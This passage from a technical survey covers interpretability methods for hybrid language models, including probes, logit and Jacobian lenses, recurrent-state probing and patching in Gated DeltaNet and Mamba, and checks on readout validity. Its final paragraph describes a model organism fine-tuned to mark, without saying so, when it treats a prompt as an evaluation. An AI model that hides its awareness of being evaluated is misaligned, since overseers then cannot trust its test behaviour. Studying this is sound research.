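In the Gated DeltaNet hybrid, accuracy rose by 47 points at layer 9 and by 19 points at layer 13, both full-attention layers, and fell at the linear-attention layers between them. It also fell slightly at layer 11, another full-attention layer, so full attention did not always improve accuracy. The transformer's largest gain was at layer 10, so odd-numbered layers have no general advantage.

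The windowed hybrid serves as a control because its 128-token window cannot reach most of the text. The linear-attention hybrids show a similar pattern, which suggests that their recurrent layers contributed little to finding the number. In a separate test, Qiao and colleagues limited each layer type to roughly the last 2,000 tokens. Limiting the recurrent layers barely affected long-text prediction, but limiting full attention made it much worse.

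Because the probes were fitted separately at each layer, they could adapt to a change of coordinates. The steps therefore probably reflect new information reaching the last token. But the models have only 104 million non-embedding parameters, and the study removed the short convolution that Gated DeltaNet normally includes. A larger hybrid may use its recurrent layers differently.

### A readable concept that has lost its effect

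The information in these tests appears word for word in the prompt. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) studies an intermediate concept instead. For example, the model might read a story in which the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, and then have to answer where the ball is. It has to identify Alice before it can find the garden.

They trained linear probes to recover the intermediate name at the last token in twelve models, including versions of Nemotron-H and Granite 4.0. Five are hybrids that alternate attention and recurrent layers. In all five, the probe's largest improvement came at an attention layer. If the largest improvement came at a random layer in each model, all five would land on attention layers about once in 40,000 times, or once in 3,000 if the two Nemotron-H models, which place attention identically, count as one.

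Kale and colleagues also used activation patching to test what the state does. They copied the last token's state from one story into another in which Alice was somewhere else. If the model used the name, it should favour Alice's location in the new story.

In Nemotron-H, the probe could first decode the name at layer 29. The effect of the copied state on the answer then grew up to the input of layer 40, the last attention layer, and disappeared by that layer's output. After layer 40, the state favoured the location from the original story, although the probe could still decode the name.

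In all twelve models, the probe could still read the name after the layer where the name's effect dropped most. A reading of "Alice" after such a layer is good evidence that the name can be decoded, but poor evidence that the model will still use it. Distinguishing the two requires patching the state before and after an attention layer.

Recurrent layers can also change what the model can use. In a hybrid the study calls Nano, the name's effect fell at attention layer 33, recovered mainly at recurrent layer 37, and fell again at attention layer 42. A plot of only the full-attention layers would not have shown the recovery.

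### The Jacobian lens on Qwen3.6-27B

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports the strongest independent test of the Jacobian lens on a hybrid, a partial replication of Anthropic's work on Qwen3.6-27B. The model has 64 layers, the same number as the hybrid Qwen3.5-27B. The reviewer and two collaborators fitted the lens on 25 prompts of 128 tokens and skipped the first four positions, where the states were unusually large.

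They had to write new test questions because many of the original ones did not suit the model's abilities. The lens recovered intermediate concepts in the multilingual and misspelling tests, and swapping concepts also worked in the multilingual test. On passages that evoke a concept without naming it, the test accepted only one correct word and scores were low, but the reviewer counted this as a success because related words ranked well above others.

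Three other tests gave different results from the original. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, the reverse of the result on Claude. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions overlap. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, which the reviewer suggests may be due to experimental error or the model's weaker abilities.

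The similarity between layers also looked less orderly in Qwen. The layers with coherent readings seemed to form two or three overlapping groups, whereas in Claude they formed a distinct group. The replication did not check whether the group boundaries matched the alternating layer types, which could explain the difference. The model, prompts and questions all differed from the original, so none of the failures can be attributed to linear attention.

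The replication also found readings specific to Qwen's vocabulary. On ambiguous English sentences, the lens often showed single Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean" or "this sentence". For example, they appeared after a line that could be prose or verse, shortly before "song" or "poem".

Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognize puns or continue a rhyme. But the researchers had chosen the prompts because the tokens were prominent there. Removing the tokens' directions had little effect, and steering at a single position did not work. The reviewer calls the finding preliminary, but it is still a good reason to translate Chinese tokens in a readout from Qwen before dismissing them as noise.

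The reviewer also fitted a lens for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on four prompts, which took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs. The results seemed reasonable, but the reviewer did not check them carefully. For Qwen3.6-27B, solarkyle's *jspace lenses* provides a lens fitted on 100 Wikipedia prompts, which is useful for checking whether a reading depends on one particular fit.

### The gain on a small Qwen3.5 model

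*The Jacobian lens*, a self-published web tutorial, reports scores for both lenses on Qwen3.5-0.8B. Its author fitted the Jacobian lens on 100 Wikipedia prompts, which took about 11 hours on a laptop. The author then tested both lenses on the six groups of prompts from the Claude study, using much the same scoring method.

| Test | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 0.781 | 0.432 |
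| Order of arithmetic operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Two-step questions | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual prompts | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Passages evoking a concept | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The Jacobian lens scored higher on all six, but neither lens recovered much from the last two. The arithmetic result also makes it less likely that the lens failed to read arithmetic in the larger Qwen model simply because that model is a hybrid.

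The score uses only a concept's best rank at any layer, so it does not support the tutorial's interpretation that a higher score means a concept becomes readable earlier and at more layers. In a separate layer-by-layer count, the Jacobian lens ranked 15.8% of concepts higher than the logit lens did in the early layers. This share began to rise after about six or seven layers and peaked at 59.5% after 17 of the model's 24 layers (71% of depth). The advantage therefore peaks later than on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the logit lens had begun to catch up by 62% of depth.

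One of the tutorial's examples shows how such readings can seem more informative than they are. The French prompt asks for the season after summer. In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens showed "season" and "summer", which the logit lens ranked below 999th. But the prompt contains the French words for both, so the readings may just be translations of those words. The model also got the answer wrong, giving "année" (year) a probability of 67% and "automne" (autumn) 2%.

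"Season" first entered the top ten after 16 layers and "autumn" after 20. If the tutorial counts states from the embedding, as its numbering suggests, both words entered directly after a full-attention layer. This fits the steps seen with probes, but one prompt can't establish a pattern. The tutorial includes no causal tests or comparison with a tuned lens.

### Does fidelity depend on layer type?

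A readout can improve at a full-attention layer because new information arrives there, or because a linear map approximates the rest of the model better from that point on. The second possibility, a gain in fidelity, matters most for the Jacobian lens. In Qwen3.5-9B, the lens at layer 18 has to approximate layers 19 to 31, while the lens at layer 19 has to approximate only layers 20 to 31. If layer 19's derivative varies greatly between contexts, removing it from the average could improve the readout even if the layer added no new information.

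*Flash-Jacobian* (2026), a Zenodo preprint, measured how well a layer's effect can be approximated by grouping similar tokens and using one derivative for each group. It tested a hybrid model, Qwen3.5-4B, and two transformers, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini. In all three, the approximation was best in the middle layers and broke down in the late ones.

That similarity suggests depth matters more than layer type, but the reported result does not separate Qwen's full-attention layers from its linear-attention layers. The measurement also describes a layer's local behaviour for groups of tokens, whereas the Jacobian lens averages the whole path from a layer to the output over all kinds of text. A late layer can be hard to approximate locally even though the lens has to approximate only the few layers after it.

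The preprint should be read with caution, even though it compares three models. It has not been peer reviewed, and its author warns that this version contains inaccuracies. It also reports that nonlinear classifiers detected hallucinations almost perfectly within each model but performed at chance when the data came from all three. The classifiers may have learned features of each model's data that had little to do with factuality.

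A direct test would measure the error of each layer's average derivative. Let $F_\ell$ be what layer $\ell$ does to the state at one position, with earlier tokens held fixed, and $D_\ell$ its derivative averaged over many contexts. For a change $\delta$ between two real states, the relative error is

$$\varepsilon_\ell = \frac{\lVert F_\ell(h+\delta) - F_\ell(h) - D_\ell\,\delta \rVert}{\lVert F_\ell(h+\delta) - F_\ell(h) \rVert}.$$

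An error of 0 means the average derivative predicts the change exactly. Layer type would matter if full-attention layers had consistently higher errors than their neighbours, while depth would be the better explanation if errors changed smoothly across both types. Repeating the measurement without the MLPs would isolate the token-mixing parts. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, so existing studies show where information becomes readable in hybrids, but not whether linear approximations are more accurate for one layer type than the other.

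### How matched models could isolate architecture

If the logit lens became readable later in Nemotron-H 8B than in Qwen3 8B, the cause could be the recurrent layers or the training. According to the *Olmo Hybrid* paper, Nemotron-H trained on 15 trillion tokens, while Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion and used 2.4 times as much computation. Different tokenizers would also affect the comparison, because perplexities per token aren't directly comparable when token lengths differ. A detail such as Mamba's tied embeddings can easily be mistaken for an effect of recurrence.

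Several groups of models avoid much of this problem:

| Models | What they share | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B | Closely matched data, tokenizer and training recipe | Gated DeltaNet replaces windowed attention |
| Ai2's three 1B models | Size | Transformer, hybrid or purely recurrent |
| Nemotron-T-8B and Nemotron-H-8B | Training data and stream width | Mamba-2 replaces most attention, and the layer layout differs |
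| Qiao and colleagues' seven small models | Data, schedule and nearly the same size | The layer type that alternates with full attention |

The 7B Olmo pair is the most useful for lenses. Both models were trained on 6 trillion tokens with the same amount of computation. However, comparing them cannot show what happens when recurrent layers replace full attention. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes a pair that comes closer, since the baseline in that pair is a 32-layer transformer with attention in every layer.

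*Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (Ai2, 2026) suggests which tokens to compare. Ai2 found that its Olmo Hybrid model had a lower loss than its Olmo 3 model, by about 0.04 on content words such as nouns and verbs and by about 0.02 on words such as "the" and "of". The advantage nearly disappeared on tokens that repeat an earlier passage. Among the 1B models, the purely recurrent one did worst on these tokens.

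The lens comparison should therefore run both models on the same texts and report results for content words and repeated passages separately. Researchers would train a tuned lens for every layer of both models with identical settings, then measure the KL divergence of each lens's predictions from its own model's final output. This avoids mistaking a difference in the models' final accuracy for a difference between the lenses.

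If full attention causes the steps, repeated tokens should become predictable mainly at full-attention layers in both Olmo models, and the purely recurrent 1B model should show no steps. A difference between the Olmo models only at the layers that Olmo Hybrid replaced would point to Gated DeltaNet as the cause. A difference of similar size at all layers would suggest a more general change in how the model represents its predictions.

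With only one model of each kind, a difference in readings could be due to chance. Sesodia and colleagues found different readings even among small looped transformers that shared an architecture and training setup. Before attributing a gap between the 7B models to their architecture, researchers could train several small models of each type from different random initializations to see how much variation to expect.

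## Finding information held in a hybrid model's recurrent state

A readout on the residual stream misses information that a layer has stored but not retrieved for the current token. In a hybrid model, that information can be in the keys and values of the full-attention layers or in the recurrent states of the linear-attention layers.

A full-attention layer's KV cache is easier to inspect than a recurrent state because each entry comes from one token. A researcher can look at a token's entry, delete it, or check how much attention it receives. A recurrent state has no separate entries because every token writes to the same matrix, and later writes can weaken or replace earlier ones.

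### How Gated DeltaNet writes and reads

*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) presents Gated DeltaNet as an extension of plain linear attention. At token $t$, a head has a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a state matrix $S_t$. Plain linear attention adds each new value to the state under its key:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top.$$

It then multiplies the state by the query to get the layer's output, $o_t = S_t q_t$. Gated DeltaNet reads in the same way but writes in two steps. It first lets the old state decay, then moves what the state holds under the new key towards the new value:

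$$\bar S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}, \qquad S_t = \bar S_t + \beta_t\,(v_t - \bar S_t k_t)\,k_t^\top.$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the decay gate and $\beta_t$ is the write gate. *WriteSAE* (2026), a paper on sparse features of recurrent states, describes each gate in Qwen3.5 as a single number per head that the model recomputes at every token.

Suppose values are single numbers, keys have two coordinates, and the state starts at (0, 0), with no decay ($\alpha = 1$) and full write strength ($\beta = 1$). One token writes 3 under the key (1, 0), which makes the state (3, 0). The next token writes 5 under the same key. Gated DeltaNet replaces the 3 with the 5, giving (5, 0), whereas plain linear attention would add them, giving (8, 0).

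Two later tokens read the state without writing to it. The layer returns 5 for the first token, whose query is (1, 0), and 0 for the second, whose query is (0, 1). A lens at the second token does not show the value, although the state still holds it and a later token could retrieve it.

Keys in a real model overlap, so writing a value under one key also changes the values stored under others. Writing 2 under the key (0.8, 0.6) would turn the state (5, 0) into (3.4, −1.2), and the query (1, 0) would then return 3.4 instead of 5. The state matrices in Qwen3.5 have 128 key coordinates, so each can keep at most 128 values fully separate.

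Expanding the update shows how much each earlier token contributes to an output:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} w_{t,j}\, v_j, \qquad w_{t,j} = \beta_j\, k_j^\top \left(\prod_{s=j+1}^{t} \alpha_s (I - \beta_s k_s k_s^\top)\right) q_t.$$

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) and *LaTIM* (2025) derive similar weights for Mamba. These weights work like attention weights, except that they can be negative in Gated DeltaNet. They show only what a token's query retrieved. A researcher can check for content the query missed by supplying a different query. If token $j$ wrote the value $v_j$ under the key $k_j$, then $S_t k_j$ is what the state $S_t$ now holds under that key. Comparing it with $v_j$ shows whether the entry survived, and requires no training.

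### Probe maps over layers and positions

The probes of Qiao and colleagues showed steps in accuracy at full-attention layers, but they read only the last token, so they could not show where the information was before it reached that token. *Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* trains a probe for each combination of layer and token position and arranges the accuracies in a grid called a sequence-layer map. The procedure works for any architecture because every probe reads the residual stream.

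Released hybrids have a fixed arrangement of layers, which makes it hard to tell what effect the arrangement itself has. The study therefore pretrained its own 340-million-parameter hybrids with attention layers in different positions, as well as a full-attention baseline and a linear-attention baseline.

The placement of attention determined whether a hybrid could recall information from its context, but standard language-modelling scores barely differed between placements. A good perplexity is therefore no evidence that a hybrid can recall. In the full-attention models and the hybrids that could recall, the recalled information abruptly became decodable at one layer, at the position where the model predicts the answer. This did not happen in the other hybrids. In further analysis of these models and Olmo Hybrid 7B, the jump was traced to a small set of attention heads, some of which could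 be identified only by their contributions to the logits of the answer tokens.

The models' maps also differed at the positions between the fact and the question. In full-attention models, the signal disappeared from the residual stream after the fact and returned at the prediction position, where attention retrieved it. Whether a hybrid showed the same pattern depended on where its attention layer was.

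A model can still hold information at positions where a probe of the residual stream fails to find it. For example, if "mango=wood" appears early in a prompt, a probe for "wood" may succeed at that word, fail for hundreds of tokens, and succeed again at the end. In between, the KV cache or a recurrent state must hold the information, but probing the residual stream cannot show which.

### Linear attention prepares the query for full attention

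Zeng and colleagues redirected lookups in Qwen3.5-9B by replacing the last-token outputs of layers 16 to 18. They also traced where those outputs get their information. They ran the model on two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, stopping before the last token. They then copied the recurrent states of the three layers from the first run into the second, and let the second run process its own last token. In 99% of pairs, the model answered the first run's question.

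Copying the recurrent states of layers 0 to 2 or 12 to 14 had no effect, and neither did replacing the input to layer 16 at the last token while leaving the states unchanged. The information that determined the lookup was therefore in the recurrent states of layers 16 to 18, not in the residual-stream vector that a lens or probe would read at that point.

These prompts repeat the key just before the answer, as in "The value of mango is", so the recurrent states had to carry the key across only a few tokens. The experiment does not show that they could carry it across thousands. Over such a short distance, the layer's convolution history could also hold the key, so a replication should copy the recurrent state and the convolution history separately.

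Full attention compares a query with stored keys, and layers 16 to 18 could have influenced either. Zeng and colleagues recomputed layer 19's attention using either the query or the keys from a run without these layers. They measured selectivity, the log attention on the correct entry minus the average log attention on the other entries. With the altered query, selectivity fell from 5.45 to 1.36, and the correct entry ranked first in only about half the prompts. With the altered keys, selectivity was still 4.80, and the correct entry always ranked first. The linear-attention layers therefore mainly shape the query, not the stored keys.

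The layers that build the query vary with model size, as does the damage from removing them:

| Qwen3.5 model | Linear-attention layers that build the query | Accuracy without them | Answers redirected by replacing their outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 12–14 | 6% | 99% |
| 2B | 12–14 | 41% | 100% |
| 4B | 16–18 | 94% | 70% |
| 9B | 16–18 | 92% | 98% |
| 27B | Five groups of three, from 32 to 50 | 100% | 98% |
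| 35B-A3B | Three groups of three, from 24 to 34 | 34% | 75% |

In the two largest models, replacing the outputs of any single group of linear-attention layers did not redirect the answer, because different groups supply queries to different attention layers. Patching only one group could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that linear attention plays no part. In the 27B model, removal alone would not have revealed the role of the linear-attention layers at all.

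The division of labour is not specific to Gated DeltaNet. Zeng and colleagues replaced both query-building groups in Granite 4.0 7B, which use Mamba-2, with layers 16 to 18 of Qwen3.5-9B. They fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' states, without changing either model's weights. Granite's accuracy was 94%, compared with 0% when the groups were missing and 18% when the transplanted layers' linear attention was switched off. The reverse transfer worked much less well, with 46% accuracy compared with 75% for Qwen with its own layers, cut off after layer 19.

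These results all concern lookups in a list of eight pairs, and the roles of the recurrent and attention layers may differ in other tasks. Ai2 expects recurrent layers to be good at tracking things that change in a text. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu looked for function vectors, which are internal vectors that represent a task the model has learned from examples. They found them mainly in self-attention and Mamba layers, and suspect that Mamba-2 learns from examples in another way.

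### What the matrix and the convolution history carry

Besides the recurrent matrix, a Gated DeltaNet layer keeps the recent features that its convolution needs. In the Qwen3.5 models, this convolution history has four slots, so four new tokens overwrite it completely. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) shows that in small Mamba models trained to recall pairs, the convolution passed values on unchanged but shifted keys by one position, so the layer stored each value under the token before it. Such a pair enters the state only at its second token, so a state saved at the first token would not contain it.

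Cai and colleagues compared the matrix and the history while studying how one model can take over a conversation from another. In Qwen3.5-9B, they set the convolution histories to zero, let the model read four tokens, then restored either the histories or the matrices to their correct values. At the eighth token, the output's KL divergence from an undisturbed run was 0.070 with the histories restored and 0.007 with the matrices restored. By then new tokens had overwritten the zeroed slots in the histories, but the error had already spread to the matrices, where it persisted.

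In a second experiment, they converted the stored state of Qwen3.5-4B into a form the 27B model could use. They then replaced parts of the converted state with the values the 27B model would have computed itself, and measured how far that model's predictions on 18 documents were from normal.

| Part with the 27B model's own values | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.593 |
| Convolution histories | 0.618 |
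| KV caches | 0.335 |
| Recurrent matrices | 0.101 |
| KV caches and recurrent matrices | 0.017 |

Correcting the recurrent matrices helped most, so they carry information that the model needs. But the gain from correcting each store also depends on how badly the conversion had distorted it, so the table does not rank the stores by importance.

Cai and colleagues also found that a more accurate copy of the matrices can work less well. One correction reduced the relative squared error from 1.01 to 0.28 but raised the KL divergence of the continuation from 0.648 to 0.691. A likely reason is that the error counts all matrix entries equally, while later queries read only certain directions. A probe or autoencoder that explains most of the variance in a state may likewise miss the part the model uses.

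### Probing the state itself

To find out whether a hybrid has stored something that the residual stream does not show, a researcher can probe both:

1. Choose several positions, such as the token that completes the fact, some tokens in the unrelated text that follows, and the last token of the question.
2. At each position, save the residual stream, and for every linear-attention layer the recurrent matrix of each head and the convolution history.
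3. Train separate probes on each of these with the same labels, data splits and controls.
4. Compare the accuracies at each layer and position.

Researchers have to save the recurrent matrix while the model reads the text. Truncating a KV cache gives the cache as it was at an earlier token, but Cai and colleagues point out that no equivalent step recovers an earlier recurrent matrix.

If the probe succeeds on the state but fails on the residual stream, the layer has stored the information but has not retrieved it for the current token in a form the probe can read. If it fails on both, the information may be in a KV cache, encoded nonlinearly, or gone.

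*Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) used state probes to find out why Mamba-2 models are poor at retrieval. Each prompt names a person and then lists many people with their details, so the model receives the name before the list. In the probing experiment, each entry gave one of 20 professions, and the probes had to recover the named person's profession from the states saved after that person's entry. They succeeded more often, and from earlier layers, when the word "target" marked the entry. On the original task, which used phone numbers, adding this word more than doubled an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long lists. Without the marker, therefore, retrieval failed mostly because the state held too little of the answer, rather than because the model failed to read it out.

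Residual-stream probes showed why. With the marker, they separated the relevant entry from the others after one or two layers, but without it this took nearly ten. The gates that control writing to the recurrent state reflected the difference only several layers later, after some of the layers that matter most for storage had already processed the entry. A residual-stream probe that detects that an entry matters therefore does not prove that the model has stored it. These were pure Mamba models, and a hybrid could still find the entry with full attention.

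#### A Jacobian lens for recurrent states

Unlike a probe, a Jacobian lens doesn't need labels. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) flattened each layer's recurrent state into one long vector and averaged the derivative of the final residual-stream states with respect to that vector. Multiplying a flattened recurrent state by the resulting matrix gives a vector that the unembedding can convert into token logits.

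Wang and Reid worked with Mamba layers. For a Gated DeltaNet layer, the update equation gives the derivative $G_t$ of any later quantity $Z$ with respect to $S_t$, working backwards from the end of the text:

$$G_t = \frac{\partial Z}{\partial o_t}\, q_t^\top + \alpha_{t+1}\, G_{t+1}\,(I - \beta_{t+1} k_{t+1} k_{t+1}^\top).$$

The first term is the effect of what the current token reads, and the second is the effect through later states. Without the second term, the lens would miss content that only later tokens read from this layer.

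The table shows how well the lenses recovered intermediate concepts in a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters. The prompts are the six groups from the Claude study, and the scores use the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Residual stream | Recurrent state | State with shuffled coordinates | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.021 | 0.679 |
| Multilingual prompts | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.056 | 0.647 |
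| Order of arithmetic operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.164 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.049 | 0.114 |
| Passages evoking a concept | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.022 | 0.231 |
| Misspelled words | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.040 | 0.714 |

The state lens did better on all six groups, and the shuffled control shows that this advantage is not due only to the state's larger size. The evidence for hybrids is weaker. In Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5, adding the state reading improved on the residual-stream lens in four of the six groups. Neither lens reads the attention layers' KV caches.

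Reading at several token positions matters as much as reading the recurrent state. One prompt asked what the US state with the Space Needle borders to the north. At one layer of the Mamba-2 model, "Seattle" ranked first in the recurrent state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 at every layer during the words "its northern border", then returned at the last token. But the answer depends on Washington, so "Seattle" may be an association with the landmark that the model didn't need to answer the question. In another prompt, about the month whose birthstone is emerald, "May" appeared late in the residual stream and never reached the state lens's top 100.

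The choice of layers can change the result considerably, so a low count from a few layers is weak evidence of what a model remembers. Wang and Reid gave the models lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words ranked among the state lens's top five at any layer. For Mamba-1, the average was 0.3 words with a sparse selection of layers and 7.5 with 63 of the model's 64 layers.

### Patching and editing the state

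The safest first way to test whether the model uses the information is to copy whole states between two prompts, as Zeng and colleagues did, because the model produced each copied state itself. The prompts should have the same length and differ only in the fact under study. Copying the residual stream alone, the recurrent states alone, and then both shows which of them carries the effect. In a hybrid model, the KV caches also need to be copied in a separate run.

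Edits to single concepts are less reliable. Wang and Reid asked models for a member of a category, such as a country, and tried to change the answer by editing only the recurrent state. Swapping the lens coordinates of two concepts, as in the Claude study, brought the new word into the top five in 1 of 335 trials on Mamba-2 and none of 621 on Nemotron-3.5. A modified edit, which pushes towards the new concept whatever the sign of the old coordinate, succeeded in 258 and 489 of these trials, respectively. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use its recurrent state. The two edits differ in size, so the comparison does not show that one is more efficient.

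Making a model say a word is easier than making it reason with the word. On two-step questions, the modified edit to the state gave the right new answer in 16 of 90 trials on Mamba-3. Editing the state and the residual stream together did so in none, mostly because the model named the inserted concept instead of answering the question about it. For example, when an elephant was replaced with a snake in a question about the animal's nose, editing the state alone led to "tongue", while editing both led to "snake".

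Removing up to ten lens directions from Mamba-2's state at each position in all the middle layers did not make any of its 37 originally correct answers wrong. The concepts were readable from the state, but the model did not need those directions to answer correctly.

For Gated DeltaNet, the update rule itself suggests a more precise edit. To replace what a head stores under a key $k$ of length 1 with a new value $v'$, set

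$$S' = S + (v' - Sk)\,k^\top.$$

Reading with $k$ now returns $v'$, and queries at right angles to $k$ return the same values as before. In the earlier example, replacing 5 with 7 turns (5, 0) into (7, 0).

*WriteSAE* studies edits that add a single outer product of two vectors to the recurrent state. Its formula predicts an edit's effect on the logits from how much of the edit survives until a later token, how well that token's query matches it, and how the retrieved vector affects the output. The formula captured the largest logit changes in the main tests, but on one head of Qwen3.5-4B and one of Mamba-2 it was less accurate than always predicting the average change. The effect of an edit therefore has to be measured for each head.

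### Size, heads and decay

Recurrent states are much larger than residual-stream vectors. Based on the layout Cai and colleagues describe, each Gated DeltaNet layer of Qwen3.5-27B has 48 matrices of 128 by 128, or 786,432 numbers, and the model's 48 Gated DeltaNet layers together hold about 38 million. A probe that distinguishes 20 professions using one layer's state would have nearly 16 million weights, enough to memorize any ordinary dataset. Small models have the same problem. The one-layer Gated DeltaNet of width 128 in *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) has 8,192 state elements. Multiplying each matrix by the key of interest before probing reduces it from 16,384 numbers to 128.

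Each head also has its own coordinates and decay. Averaging matrices across heads would mix unrelated coordinates, and a single probe on all heads does not show which of them holds the information. Heads within a layer can differ sharply. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *HydraHead* that only a few heads per layer of a full-attention model contributed much to retrieving an answer from a long text. Training a separate probe for each head and choosing among them with a validation set is more informative. In Qwen3.5-27B, each group of three matrices shares the same queries and keys, so a researcher can read all three with one key.

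Decay makes states from different positions hard to compare. If a head keeps 99% of its state at each token, an entry shrinks to 37% of its size after 100 tokens even if nothing overwrites it. A probe trained on states from just after a fact appears in the text may fail on later states because their scale has changed. Training probes at several distances, or rescaling each head's state matrix to a standard size, helps distinguish this change in scale from loss of information.

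A small entry in the state can still be useful, because the layer normalizes what it reads before adding it to the residual stream. If everything that a query retrieves has shrunk equally, normalization largely restores its size. The entry's size relative to whatever else the same query returns is therefore what matters, so the retrieved vector $S_t q_t$ is useful to record along with the state.

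## Testing a readout before relying on it

A faulty readout rarely produces an error message. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* describes six faulty measurements from one research programme, each of which returned a number that looked like a finding. The following procedure starts with the cheapest tests:

1. Write down the claim and the sense of validity it needs.
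2. Check that the readout reproduces the model's output at the final layer.
3. Choose a metric that fits the claim.
4. Run baselines that lack the information in question.
5. Compare the readout with a method that works differently.
6. Intervene on what the readout detects.
7. Report the results for every layer.

### The claim and the final-layer check

The claim determines which later steps matter. "The state at layer 14 contains France" requires decodability, so baselines are essential and an intervention is optional. "The lens shows what the model is about to answer" requires output agreement. "The model first identifies the country" requires causal use, which a readout alone cannot establish. The plan should also specify the target words, layers, token positions and cutoffs at this stage, because choosing them after seeing the readings can make almost any lens look good.

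*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a match of over 99% between the logit lens at the final layer and the model's output, and rightly calls this check a "tautology". A match shows that the code is correct but gives no evidence about earlier layers. The toy model from the earlier sections passes this check perfectly, yet the lens gives the wrong token at its middle layer.

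A tuned lens or a Jacobian lens should match the logit lens when its matrix is the identity and any constant term is zero. Probes have no equivalent test, so they depend on controls such as shuffled labels and selectivity.

### Four metrics and how they mislead

| Metric | Definition | Sense of validity it can support |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Average of $\log(p/q_\ell)$, weighted by the model's probabilities $p$ | Output agreement |
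| Top-token agreement | Share of positions where lens and model have the same top token | Output agreement |
| Rank of a target | One plus the number of tokens that score higher than the target | Decodability, if the target is a known concept |
| Share of targets in the top $k$ | Share of prompts on which the target's rank is at most $k$ | Decodability, if the targets are known concepts |

A lens can score well on KL divergence and badly on top-token agreement, or the reverse. If the model gives "Paris" 51% and "the" 49%, while the lens gives them 49% and 51%, the KL divergence is only about 0.001 bits, but the top tokens differ. If the model gives "Paris" 95% and the lens gives it 30%, with the rest spread over many tokens in the same proportions as in the model, the top tokens agree, but the divergence is 1.4 bits. A lens that correctly shows "France" when the answer is "Paris" also scores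 worse on both metrics.

A lens can rank target tokens highly even if it ignores the model's state. Suppose a lens always lists the vocabulary in order of frequency, and the model's next tokens on five prompts are a comma, "the", "of", "is" and "Paris". These targets might rank 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 8th and 4,000th, which gives a median rank of 3 and puts four of the five in the top ten. The same problem occurs with less common targets. If the lens ranks an intermediate concept such as "water" 800th out of 150,000 on every prompt, that is still in the top 1%, far above the average for a random ordering.

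The formula for the score explains why real lenses can behave partly like this. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that a token's rank in the Jacobian lens depends only on the inner product of the state with that token's direction $d_\ell(w)$. Writing $\bar h_\ell$ for the average state at layer $\ell$ gives

$$\langle d_\ell(w), h_\ell\rangle = \langle d_\ell(w), \bar h_\ell\rangle + \langle d_\ell(w), h_\ell - \bar h_\ell\rangle.$$

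The average term is the same on every prompt, so a token with a large average term always ranks well. Only the other term contains evidence about the particular prompt. Both terms raise a readout's score on a benchmark of ordinary next tokens, such as the one in the GPT-2 replication.

The share of targets in the top $k$ has the same weakness and also depends on the cutoff. Davide and Collovà used the top ten, while *Silent Alarm* (2026), a study of how models recognize dangerous requests, uses the top 100 for all its metrics. Either choice is acceptable, but a larger $k$ produces more accidental hits, especially in a search over many words and layers. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a list of 50 words and 60 layers, random orderings would produce an average of two top-100 hits per prompt, since 50 × 60 × 100 / 150,000 = 2. Results at several cutoffs show whether a conclusion depends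 on the choice of $k$.

### Baselines for the prompt, the position and the word list

The most useful baseline for a lens is to decode a state from another prompt and look for the original prompt's target. The other prompt should have the same form, and the state should come from the same layer and the equivalent position. A lens that lists common tokens scores equally well on both states. If all the prompts are about countries, this baseline also detects a lens that shows country names without identifying the right country.

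A low score should also be compared with a baseline. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* measured how far various directions in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lie inside a three-dimensional subspace for moral content. At the last token before the model's response, moral directions that were not used to build the subspace scored 0.40 to 0.47. The 95th percentile for random directions, drawn to match the variation of the states, was 0.557. Since known moral directions did not score above this baseline, a low score at this position cannot show that another direction has no moral content.

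The cause was that the states vary in few directions at this token. The participation ratio measures this as

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the main directions of variation. It was 14.7 at this token, against 62.8 at the last token of the request. In such a narrow space, a random direction overlaps heavily with any three-dimensional subspace, by roughly $\sqrt{3/14.7} = 0.45$. The equivalent precaution for a lens is to include a concept that the state almost certainly holds. If the lens cannot find that concept at a position, its failure to find another one there means little.

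Claims about a topic rather than a single word need a list of words, and the choice of list can matter as much as the choice of lens. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer when it treats a prompt as an evaluation, without mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. They used the presence or absence of the sign to label each response, then tested whether a Jacobian lens could predict the label from the model's state just before it begins to reason.

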